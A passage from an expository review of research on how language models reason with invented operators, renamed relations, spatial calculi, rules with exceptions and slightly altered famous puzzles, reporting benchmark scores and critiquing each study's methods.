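| DREM | True | False | False | True | A and B have the same value |
| ZENT | False | True | True | False | exactly one of A and B is True |

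ZENT is XOR under another name, and the researchers included it to separate the effect of a new name from the effect of a less common rule. The other four aren't new rules either, because only 16 two-input truth tables exist and logic textbooks cover all of them.

A problem applies one operator several times in a row, and its depth is the number of applications. At depth 3 the question might be the value of ((A DREM B) DREM C) DREM D, where A is True, B is False, C is False and D is True. The prompt supplies the table, so the solver only has to look up three rows:

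1. True DREM False is False.
2. False DREM False is True.
3. True DREM True is True, which is the answer.

Rao and colleagues gave five models 50 problems per operator at each depth from 1 to 10, but did not test QwQ-32B at depths 6, 8 and 9. The "new" columns below cover BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM.

| Model | Depth 5, standard | Depth 5, new | Depth 10, standard | Depth 10, new | Largest gap (points) |
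|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.0% | 12.0, at depth 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 5.0, at depth 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.5% | 87.5% | 94.0% | 76.5% | 28.0, at depths 8 and 9 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.5, at depth 10 |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 94.0% | 88.5% | 89.5% | 6.5, at depth 3 |

By these figures, most of the models could apply a rule they had just read. o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, was almost perfect throughout. Llama was the exception, but its gap between the standard and new operators can't be attributed to novelty alone, because the operators have different truth tables and some tables are harder to chain than others.

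Although accuracy was equal, both models used more tokens on the new operators. At depth 5, GPT-4o averaged 141 tokens on the standard operators and 343 on the new ones, while o3-mini averaged 227 and 630. GPT-4o's average for the standard operators was low mainly because it answered every AND and OR problem with a single token. Rao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has internalised those two operators.

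Models may score well on long chains simply by giving the more common answer. A chain of ANDs is True only if all its values are True. At depth 5 there are six random values, so the right answer is False 63 times out of 64, and a model that always answered False would score about 98%. An OR chain of the same depth is True 63 times out of 64. Of the new operators, BLIF chains are nearly always False and QUEX chains nearly always True. High scores on long chains of these four operators are therefore weak evidence that a model applied the rule.

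XOR and ZENT make a better comparison, because they share a truth table and their answers split evenly between True and False. At depth 5, GPT-4o used 187 tokens on XOR and 357 on ZENT, almost twice as many, though only the name was new.

### Guesses, swapped operators and wrong final answers

Many of the errors were short guesses. GPT-4o solved every problem at depth 1. At depth 2, its accuracy on TARN fell to 36%, worse than a coin flip, and its answers averaged five tokens. At depth 3, it wrote 321 tokens on average and got 98% right, because the problems were long enough to make it work through them.

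The prompt had encouraged the guesses by asking for only "True" or "False". GPT-4o followed this instruction at depth 2 but mostly ignored it for the new operators at depth 3. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning in a smaller follow-up, its depth-2 accuracy on TARN rose from 33% to 100%. A prompt that walked the model through each table lookup raised its accuracy on TARN by 62 points.

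Guessing explains much of Llama's gap as well. Once a QUEX chain reaches True it stays True, so at depth 9 the right answer is True 1,023 times out of 1,024, yet Llama scored only 40%. Its wrong answers averaged two tokens, which is too few to work through the table, and its right ones averaged 340. The scores therefore reflect when Llama writes out its steps more than whether it can follow the rule. Rao and colleagues instead conclude that Llama has trouble with the logic of new operators, since it scored at least 92% on ZENT at the same depths.

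Models also make substitution errors, in which they apply a familiar operator in place of the new one. Rao and colleagues looked for these by checking whether each wrong answer matched the answer a standard operator would give. At depth 2, all 14 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors on DREM matched AND, and all six of Llama's matched OR. At depths 3 to 5, the errors matched XOR, the opposite of DREM. The researchers interpreted this as a shift towards a more similar operator.

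That shift is an artefact of the arithmetic. DREM always gives the opposite of XOR, and in a chain, two reversals cancel out. At depths 2 and 4, a DREM chain therefore has the same answer as an XOR chain, so no wrong answer can match XOR. At depths 3 and 5, one reversal is left over, so the two chains have opposite answers. In the example above, XOR would give True, True and finally False, while DREM's final answer is True. Because there are only two possible answers, every wrong answer at those depths matches XOR, whatever caused it.

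The matches at depth 2 are better evidence, but a tendency to favour one answer could also produce them. A wrong answer that matches AND is always a False where the right answer was True. A model that tended to answer False when unsure would match AND in about three cases out of four, and would do so 14 times in a row about 2% of the time. So Claude probably treated DREM somewhat like AND. Llama's six matches with OR could easily come from a tendency to answer True.

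Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes reasoned correctly to the end and then gave the wrong answer. It made 31 errors at depth 7, and in every one it looked up all seven results correctly, arrived at True, and then answered False. When the researchers put these chains of thought into new conversations and asked what the last step had computed, Claude got all 31 right and GPT-4o got 30. A second set of problems produced 34 more errors of the same kind. These errors disappeared under the prompt with explicit table lookups, and at depth 8 Claude's accuracy recovered without any help.

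Rao and colleagues suggest that chains first become too long for Claude to extract the answer reliably at depth 7, but this wouldn't explain why Claude had no trouble with longer chains. New names can't be the whole cause, since eight of the 31 errors were on IF-THEN. A test that grades only the final answer would count all these errors as reasoning failures, even though the written reasoning was correct.

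### Whether the name alone matters

A limit on response length can exaggerate how much renaming an operator hurts accuracy. When Rao and colleagues capped responses at 256 tokens, GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR and 44% on ZENT at depth 5. GPT-4o typically writes about 190 tokens for XOR but over 350 for ZENT, so the cap cut off many ZENT responses before they reached an answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, its score on ZENT rose to 100%.

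Having removed this artefact, they conclude that a name by itself doesn't affect reasoning. They base the conclusion on depth 5, where no model showed a significant difference between XOR and ZENT. At other depths some did:

| Model and depth | XOR | ZENT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, depth 2 | 62% | 82% |
| QwQ-32B, depth 2 | 98% | 74% |
| QwQ-32B, depth 3 | 100% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, depth 7, first set | 100% | 80% |
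| Claude Sonnet 4, depth 7, second set | 100% | 82% |

With 50 problems per cell, a difference like 100% against 82% would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The study allows dozens of such comparisons, so a single odd result would be weak evidence, but Claude's gap appeared in both sets of problems.

The causes seem to differ between models. GPT-4o did better on ZENT because the unfamiliar name led it to write more, an average of 52 tokens compared with one for XOR. In its errors on ZENT at depth 7, Claude worked out the right value and then stated the wrong one. The researchers didn't collect response lengths for QwQ-32B, so it's unclear whether the 4,096-token limit cut off some of its answers.

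So the name didn't stop these models from applying the rule, but it changed how they applied it, and at some depths that changed their scores. In other tasks, the choice of new name can matter a great deal. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* reports that QwQ-32B's accuracy on renamed Blocksworld problems ranged from 5% to 47% depending on the set of names. Accuracy was lowest when the names formed a coherent story about something else, such as gardening.

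How a prompt states an operator's rule can matter as much as the operator's name. At depth 2, GPT-4o scored 72.5% on the new operators when the prompt gave truth tables and 93.5% when it gave the same definitions as code. At depth 1, it scored higher with truth tables (100%) than with code (72%).

### New names for family relations

The models in the Novel Operator Test are from 2025 or earlier. In *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, Pashby (2026) tested two sizes each of two newer models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, in September 2026. His problems also look more like the enemies puzzle, because the solver has to compose relations between people.

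Pashby made 500 pairs of puzzles, each with one version in familiar words and one in invented words. In one pair, the familiar version says that Julia and Ben are siblings and that Ben is Eric's parent, then asks what Julia is to Eric (his aunt). The other version defines "wug" as "are siblings" and "nuk" as "is a parent of", then gives the facts as wug(Julia, Ben) and nuk(Ben, Eric). The relations are still ordinary family relations, and the prompt explains each invented word in plain English.

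The models first had to answer immediately, without writing any steps. In other runs they could reason for up to a set number of tokens:

| Model | Immediate: familiar | Immediate: invented | Gap (points) | 512 tokens: familiar | 512 tokens: invented | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6% | 29.0% | 35.6 | 83.6% | 84.8% | -1.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8% | 70.2% | 26.6 | 99.8% | 98.6% | 1.2 |
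| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2% | 86.2% | 12.0 | 99.6% | 99.8% | -0.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4% | 93.0% | 5.4 | 96.8% | 95.4% | 1.4 |

Even in 2026, new names for well-known relations could make a model miss an additional third of the problems if it had to answer immediately. A few hundred tokens of reasoning eliminated nearly all of these extra errors. But with only 32 tokens of reasoning, all four models did worse on the invented version than they did with reasoning mode switched off, although Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B often wrote some working in their answers when it was off. Pashby suspects that the 32-token limit forced some models to answer halfway through their working.

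In one problem, Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is what Adam is to Iris. All four models answered "son-in-law" when the problem used familiar words. When it used invented words, three of them answered "husband", which is what Adam is to Kevin, and Gemma 4 26B answered "brother-in-law". The three had understood the invented word for marriage but didn't go on to use the fact that Iris is Kevin's parent.

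The invented words may not explain all of these gaps. Qwen3.8-27B often gave an answer that wasn't on the list of accepted terms, such as "grandchild" where the test required "grandson" or "granddaughter", and it did this more often in the invented version. Counting only accepted terms, it scored 82.0% and 57.3%. Most of Qwen3.8-Max's gap comes from problems about great-aunts and great-uncles. Without them it shrinks to 1.4 points, which could be chance. The invented prompts are also longer, because they include the definitions, and they can list the facts in a different order.

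Changing the instructions could remove the gap between familiar and invented words without any extra reasoning. On a harder set of problems, Gemma 4 31B's gap fell from 35.6 points to 4.0 when the prompt listed the 15 possible answers. With the same list, Qwen3.8-27B did better with invented words than with familiar ones. The list may have helped by showing that the puzzle was about families.

The models probably translate the made-up words back into family terms when they have room to. Pashby told them not to, but they ignored the instruction. His results therefore show how well a model can use a new word for a relation it already knows, which is easier than using a new relation. The test also leaves out the strongest commercial models of late 2026, and the small gap for Qwen3.8-Max gives little reason to expect a large one from them.

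New names for people seem to reduce accuracy much less than new names for relations. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models two facts about three people or things and asked about a relation that followed from them. The relations included family ties, comparisons of age, and interactions that can be positive or negative, a little like friends and enemies. Sufficiently large models answered most kinds of question reliably, and did as well when the people or things had synthetic names. This makes sense because a solver doesn't need to know what "Julia" means, but can't combine the facts after losing track of what an invented relation like "nuk" means.

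### Relations between regions

One drawback of family relations is that everyone uses them daily. Researchers in artificial intelligence have long studied more technical sets of relations, called calculi, for reasoning about space and time. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) tested 32 models on nine of these calculi. In most of the 1,806 questions, the model must compose two relations and list every possible result. An answer counts only if the list is exactly right.

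One of the calculi, RCC-8, has eight relations between regions. Two regions can be disconnected, touch only at their boundaries, partly overlap or coincide. In the other four relations, one region lies inside the other, either touching its boundary or not. Composition can leave all eight relations possible, as it does when we know only that x and z are both disconnected from y. For example, France and Spain are both disconnected from Japan, and they touch each other. France and Paris are also both disconnected from Japan, but France contains Paris.

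GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored highest, at 92% across the nine calculi. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released less than two years earlier, scored 6%. GPT-5.1 scored only 22%, although the older GPT-5 scored 90%. GPT-5.1 adjusts its reasoning length automatically, and here it averaged 24 tokens per answer, compared with more than 4,000 for GPT-5. A researcher who tested only GPT-5.1 might have concluded that language models can't compose spatial relations.

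Cohn and Blackwell ran a larger set of questions on a single model, OpenAI's o1, to find out how much the relation names matter. They kept the English definitions but replaced the names with made-up ones, such as "asharge" for "disconnected" and "extrave" for "coincident". The prompt didn't mention RCC-8. The made-up names made little difference to o1's accuracy on most of the calculi, and they gave the best results on the hardest one, which has 22 relations.

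Another version swapped the usual RCC-8 names, so that EQ, which normally stands for "equal", meant that two regions touch only at their boundaries. o1 scored 0.80 on this version. It scored 0.81 when the prompt named RCC-8 but defined none of the relations, so it had clearly memorised the calculus. With the names swapped, relying on their usual meanings would often have produced wrong answers. o1 must have used the definitions in the prompt, either by reasoning from them or by recognising which standard relation each one described.

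o1's accuracy on RCC-8 fell to 0.53 in only one version, which combined made-up names with small diagrams in place of the English definitions. In the diagrams, X marks space that only region x occupies, Y marks space that only y occupies, and B marks space that both occupy. "Therine", the made-up name for partial overlap, appeared as XXBBYY, and "delizzy", for a region that lies inside another without touching its boundary, as YBBY.

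The made-up names alone can't explain this fall, because o1 did about as well as usual when the names came with English definitions. The diagrams did little harm when they came with the standard names, but o1 could then ignore them and rely on what it had learned about RCC-8. It had to get each relation's meaning from its diagram only when the names were also made up. Reading a diagram is a different skill from composing relations. A diagram gives one or two examples, and the solver has to work out which features matter, such as whether a Y appears on both sides of the Bs, and which don't, such as the number of letters. The score of 0.53 is therefore better evidence that o1 had trouble reading text diagrams than that it couldn't compose unfamiliar relations.

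### Rules with exceptions

The rules so far have no exceptions, and a conclusion that follows from them stays true. Everyday rules often do have exceptions. Birds normally fly, so we expect a bird called Pip to fly, until we learn that Pip is a penguin. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests this kind of reasoning in conversations about made-up things such as kitylus and deraws. A conversation might begin with a rule that kitylus normally glow and the fact that Atool is a kitylu. Each later message adds a fact that supports the conclusion that Atool glows, defeats it or is irrelevant. After each message the model has to answer yes, no or unknown.

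The test includes 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. Some of the conversations use general rules with exceptions, as in the example. Others use a hierarchy of categories, in which a property passes down from a category to its members unless something blocks it. GPT-5.1 got 64% of the yes-or-no questions right in the easier conversations about general rules and 55% in the harder ones. On simple hierarchies, it got 93% right in the easier conversations and 71% in the harder ones.

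The models were much better at keeping a conclusion than at giving it up, which Sadhu and colleagues call confirmation bias. In the conversations about general rules, after GPT-5.1 had answered yes, it was right about 97% of the time when a new fact supported the conclusion but only 3.5% of the time when the new fact defeated it.

Many models seemed to detect that the new fact counted against the conclusion. After each message, the models answered a separate question about whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly chose "weakened" in 95.4% of the cases where a fact defeated its earlier answer, but corrected that answer in only 20.3% of them. This resembles Claude's errors at depth 7, where a correct result also did not appear in the final answer. But the models were less reliable at judging the new facts than the 95.4% suggests. When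 the researchers asked about the effect first, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the same kind of case dropped from 97.0% to 26.4%.

Extra reasoning again made a large difference for Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without a thinking mode. In the conversations about general rules, the model without thinking mode was 67 points more accurate on supporting facts than on defeating ones. With thinking mode, the gap was less than one point. Reasoning doesn't always remove the gap, however, since GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model and still had a gap of 67 points.

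The main results of Sadhu and colleagues have no matching version in familiar words, so they show that many models struggle to withdraw a conclusion, but not that invented words made this harder. Familiar words might even have made it harder, if a model had learned in training whether the creature in question could fly.

### New structure in ordinary words

A test can also use no invented words and make only the structure new. In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) asked models to design finite automata, simple machines that read a string one letter at a time and accept or reject it. A machine has a fixed number of states. Each letter moves it from one state to another, and the state it ends in determines whether it accepts the string. Computer science students learn to build these machines, so many worked examples are online.

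The researchers collected 90 published problems, such as one about a machine that accepts a string of a's and b's only if the third letter from the end is an a. They then made 180 new ones, writing 60 by hand and generating the other 120 by building random machines and deriving a formula for the strings each one accepts. The models answered every question about definitions correctly, so they had learned what a finite automaton is.

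| Model | Published problems | New problems | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% | 63.5 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 89.5% | 59.1% | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% | 55.7 |

The drops for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are larger than any gap in the tests with made-up operators or relations, and they happened without any unfamiliar words. Shelat and colleagues conclude that success on the published problems mostly reflects memory. But the new problems are also harder. One asks for strings whose fourth letter from the end is an a and in which "bb" never comes before an a. To check the fourth letter from the end, a machine has to track the last four letters instead of the last three, which takes 16 states instead of 8, and it also has to check the second condition. Of the 180 new problems, 74 fall into the hardest category, where the smallest correct machine usually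 has 13 states or more.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered all three models' scores on the new problems by between 4 and 7 points, perhaps because an early misreading of the formula carried through to the finished machine. Hints were more useful. A model was first shown some strings that its machine handled wrongly, then told which part of its reasoning was at fault, and finally given the exact error. The models eventually corrected all of their failures on the easy new problems, but never corrected between 39% and 54% of their failures on the hardest ones. The easy problems were just as new as the hard ones, so difficulty must account for part of what looks like a failure of memory.

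## Famous puzzles with a small change

Renaming removes the words a model knows, whereas a model given a famous puzzle with a small change may recognise the puzzle and answer the version it remembers. A mild form of this second problem appeared in the tests with made-up operators, where Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to apply AND instead of a new rule.

Researchers usually test for this failure by making the puzzle easier. If a model solves a hard puzzle and then fails an easier one that looks almost the same, difficulty can't be the reason it failed.

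### Easy versions of 97 puzzles

Unpuzzles, a test from Google DeepMind, pairs 97 famous puzzles with trivial versions. People wrote each trivial version by changing the original just enough to make the answer obvious (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*).

One of the original puzzles has 100 closed lockers in a row. The first person opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third opens or closes every third one, depending on its current state, and so on until 100 people have walked past. Ten lockers end up open. In the easy version, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. A Gemini model answered 10 to both versions.

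Another original puzzle is about chameleons. An island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon ones, and when two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, but the proof takes some thought. Each meeting removes one chameleon from two of the colours and adds two to the third, so the difference between any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two colours would both have none, a difference of zero. Two of the colours must therefore start with a difference that is a multiple of three, but the differences here are 2, 2 and 4.

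The easy version has 15 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. The purple and yellow ones pair off, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon.

Gemini 1.5 Pro worked through the remainders after division by three, as in the original proof, and wrongly answered no. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but it also used the remainders. Its argument showed only that an all-maroon island isn't ruled out, and left out the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

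All ten models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. The drop was smallest for o3, from 87.6% to 74.2%, and largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 79.4% to 17.5%.

The wrong answers suggest that the models drew on memory of the original puzzles. Malek and colleagues read the solutions of eight of the models and looked for assumptions or steps that belonged to the original puzzle. By their count, 32 of o1's 39 wrong answers contained such material, and 22 of those 32 followed the original solution almost exactly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30 of 36 wrong answers contained it, and 20 of those were near copies.

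Some models mentioned the change but explained it away. In one puzzle, four people with supplies have to cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg. The easy version raises the limit to 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated a total weight of 290 kg and wrote that this was within the limit. It then wrote that they couldn't all cross at once because the boat could only carry 300 kg, and planned five crossings. In a riddle about counting ducks, the easy version replaces one duck with a chicken. o1 interpreted "Chicken" as one duck's nickname and gave the original answer.

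The scores don't show how well models handle small changes in general. The puzzle editors were instructed to check that large models still got each easy version wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. So at least one model had already failed on each of the 97 edits.

### The same easy puzzle in a new setting

A model could fail an easy version of a puzzle because its familiarity with the original interferes, or because it can't solve the easy problem. To separate these explanations, Malek and colleagues took 64 easy versions whose answers were simple to check and retold them in new settings. For example, the chameleons became football fans, with 31 supporting Spurs, 31 supporting Arsenal and 49 supporting Chelsea. When fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. Each Spurs fan can meet an Arsenal fan, so everyone can end up supporting Chelsea.

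| Model | Original | Easy version | Easy version, retold | Gain from retelling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% | 9 |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% | 6 |
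| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% | 5 |

Every model did better on the retold versions. The two easy versions need the same reasoning and have the same kind of answer, so a model that lacked the ability should fail both. If a model solves the football fan version but misses the chameleon version, the wording of the chameleon puzzle must have caused the error. New names had the opposite effect in the planning problems, where they usually lowered accuracy.

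The way the retold versions were produced makes the gains look larger than they are. A model, either o1 or a Gemini Flash model, wrote each one and then tried to solve it, writing another if it failed. So a retold puzzle was kept only if at least one model could solve it, while the matching easy version was kept only if a model had failed to solve it. Both filters widen the gap between scores on the two versions. For o3, the gain was only about three puzzles out of 64, which is small enough to come from the filters or from chance. The boat and the chicken are better evidence of interference from memory than the exact size of the gains.

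Even when the puzzles were retold, o1 missed 41% of them, though it had solved 77% of the much harder originals. Some retold puzzles may still be recognisable, because three groups that convert each other in pairs are an unusual arrangement whether they are lizards or football fans. Other errors may be unrelated to the original puzzles.

Unfamiliar names can help a model with a puzzle it remembers but make the same model less accurate on a formula it has to work out. In another task from the same paper, these models had to choose the correct negation of a logical formula from four options, and unfamiliar names made some of them less accurate. On the most deeply nested formulas, o3 scored 88% when single letters stood for the statements and 62% when random 20-character strings did. o1 fell from 75% to 62% and DeepSeek-R1 from 82% to 68%, though the margins of error are wide.

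### Riddles without the trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) measured how well each model remembered the original riddles, which Unpuzzles didn't do for its puzzles. They used 30 riddles from the internet. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that Sunday is his horse. They paired each riddle with a literal version that has no trick. In the literal version of this one, the cowboy rides out on Monday, the next day.

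Nine models answered each question ten times, giving a one-sentence explanation each time, with thinking mode off. To measure memorization, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The second column shows how many of the 30 riddles each model completed almost exactly.

| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Accuracy, genuine riddles | Accuracy, literal twins |
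|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

On average, the models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the literal twins. Looking for a trick caused 90.8% of their errors on the literal twins.

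Fascendini and colleagues then tested whether a model did worse on the twins of the riddles it remembered best. They report the results as odds ratios. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a model that is right 80% of the time has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. The odds ratio here is the number by which those odds are multiplied when the model reproduces the riddle more closely by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. A ratio of 1 would mean that memory made no difference.

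Memory of a riddle was associated with better answers to the genuine riddle and worse answers to its literal twin, as one would expect if the models were recalling the old answer. The odds ratio was 1.43 for genuine riddles (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.84) and 0.76 for the twins (0.64 to 0.90), and both intervals exclude 1. An odds ratio of 1.43 would raise accuracy from 80% to about 85%, while one of 0.76 would lower it from 50% to about 43%.

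Remembering the riddles doesn't always lead to this failure, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles almost word for word as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but scored 86.0% on the literal twins, compared with Claude's 34.6%. The researchers estimate that Gemini looked for a trick in only about 3% of its answers to the twins.

The study also tested 100 people at Princeton University, who answered three genuine riddles and three literal twins each. Unlike the models, they did better on the twins, getting 80.5% right compared with 50.5% of the genuine riddles. They looked for a trick in 63.3% of the genuine riddles and 11.6% of the twins, while the models did so in 82.7% of the genuine riddles and 49.7% of the twins.

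Hardly any of the people knew the riddles, and the researchers discarded the few answers from those who did, so this result is weaker evidence of human flexibility than it looks. It compares models that often remember the original with people who have never seen it. It can't show how someone who knows the riddle about the horse called Sunday would answer the version with Monday.

Some of the twins are also strange questions. If someone asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday, the listener may reasonably suspect a trick. The researchers therefore accepted unexpected answers that fit the facts. They also accept that looking for a trick in a riddle-like question could be a sensible guess, given how riddles usually work, but they object that the models did so without checking whether the question needed one.

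### A new story for an old solution

A model could recognise a famous puzzle by its story or by its logic. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tested the two separately with epistemic puzzles, in which people work out facts from what others know or don't know. Their paper is also called *Beyond Memorization*, but it is unrelated to the one about finite automata.

The best-known example is the muddy children puzzle. Each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks them all whether they know if they are muddy. Suppose you are one of ten children and you see exactly one muddy forehead. In the first round, that child says she knows, and everyone else says they don't. You must be clean, because if you were muddy, she would have seen the mud on your forehead and couldn't have been sure about her own.

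Two other classic stories, about wise men in coloured hats and islanders with blue eyes, have the same logic. The researchers added four new stories, keeping the numbers and the logic the same. In one, gymnasts get a list showing who else has reached the final, and their coach announces that at least one of them has. The others are about patients at a clinic, tenants in a building inspection and contestants in a singing contest.

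They also changed who could see whom. Everyone sees everyone else in the standard version, while each person sees a random selection of the others in the irregular version. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to puzzles whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no.

| Model | Standard views, classic stories | Standard views, new stories | Irregular views, classic stories | Irregular views, new stories |
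|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

With standard views, the models could apply whatever they had learned about muddy children to gymnasts, and they solved the puzzle almost as well. They did far better than GPT-4o had on the renamed Einstein puzzle, though they are newer and the puzzles are different.

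Irregular views lowered every score. Gabay and colleagues attribute much of this to the loss of a familiar pattern, but the irregular puzzles also take far more work. With standard views, the solver can find the round in which the muddy children first know they are muddy by subtracting the announced minimum from the number of muddy children and adding one. No such formula exists for irregular views. In these puzzles, the father announces that at least eight of the ten children are muddy, which leaves 56 possible arrangements, and the solver has to work out which of them each round of answers rules out. A model might fail simply because it is hard to keep track of the arrangements.

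Difficulty doesn't explain the difference between GPT-5's last two scores as easily, because only the story changed. GPT-5 did much better with the new stories, and the researchers suggest that the classic ones brought up misleading associations, which would be the same interference as in Unpuzzles. But GPT-5-nano did worse with the new stories, so familiarity seems to have helped that model.

The table leaves out five of the nine models tested because they scored close to chance on the standard muddy children puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 46%. The prompt asked for the answer on the first line and the explanation after it. The four models in the table are reasoning models, which can work through a puzzle before they write that line. The other five may have failed because they had to answer before working through the puzzle.

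### A question that was never famous

A small change can make a model fail even when there is no famous original it could have memorized. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) reports on this question: "Alice has four brothers and one sister. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is two, because Alice is also his sister.

GPT-4 was nearly always right on this version, but over 60 attempts it was almost always wrong when Alice had four sisters and one brother. Across all versions and prompts, GPT-4o averaged 65% correct and Claude 3 Opus 43%, while most other models scored below 20%.

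The models could do each part of the task. They were nearly always right when asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total, which is also the answer to the original question. Adding the redundant fact that Alice is female raised average accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between versions.

Nezhurina and colleagues attribute the swings to the numbers. Their versions of the problem also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, so the order may have contributed. A later revision of the paper reports similar swings for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two early reasoning models.

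Because the Alice question wasn't a classic, a remembered solution can't explain these errors. A drop in accuracy after a small change is therefore not enough to show that a model is reciting. The wrong answer also has to match the solution to the original puzzle, as it often did in Unpuzzles. The Alice question has been online since 2024, so a current model might now get it right from memory.

### Longer reasoning and explicit warnings

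A model might answer the original puzzle because it mistakes the change for a typo. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recitation over Reasoning* with 158 pairs of puzzles in Chinese, mostly at primary school level. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

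The researchers ran every puzzle twice, the second time with a guarantee that the wording was correct and an instruction to follow it literally. They also ran two of the models with and without thinking mode:

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered, with guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| o1 | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
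| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.7% | 21.4% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, thinking | 81.9% | 23.8% | 27.2% |

The guarantee raised accuracy on the altered puzzles by about five points on average, so only a small part of the loss came from models silently correcting what they took for a typo. But it also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the originals from 81.9% to 44.4%. Yan and colleagues found that the guarantee often made models too strict. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, models would question the definition of fairness instead of answering.

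Thinking mode raised both models' scores on the original puzzles but made almost no difference on the altered ones. By contrast, extra reasoning had helped a great deal with invented words for family relations.

Longer reasoning might even give a model more chances to fall back on a remembered solution. For *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a set of 164 altered maths problems and puzzles. One prompt included an explicit statement that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model took the statement for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In a puzzle about breeding rabbits, the first pair was permanently infertile, so the number of rabbits would never grow. A reasoning model changed "permanently" to "temporarily" and produced the usual Fibonacci sequence.

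Jang and colleagues compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. When a reasoning model reached a wrong answer, its later paragraphs were more likely than its earlier ones to resemble the original solution. The measure is rough, since a paragraph that mentions the original only to reject it may also count as resembling it. On altered problems from a maths competition, the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 42% and Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model from the same family, scored 46%. The difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that training to reason helped.

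The Unpuzzles results are more encouraging, because o3 did best on the easy versions and newer models generally did better than older ones. But o3 differs from GPT-4o in much more than the length of its reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version are a closer comparison, and the Thinking version did worse on the easy puzzles, scoring 36% against 53%.

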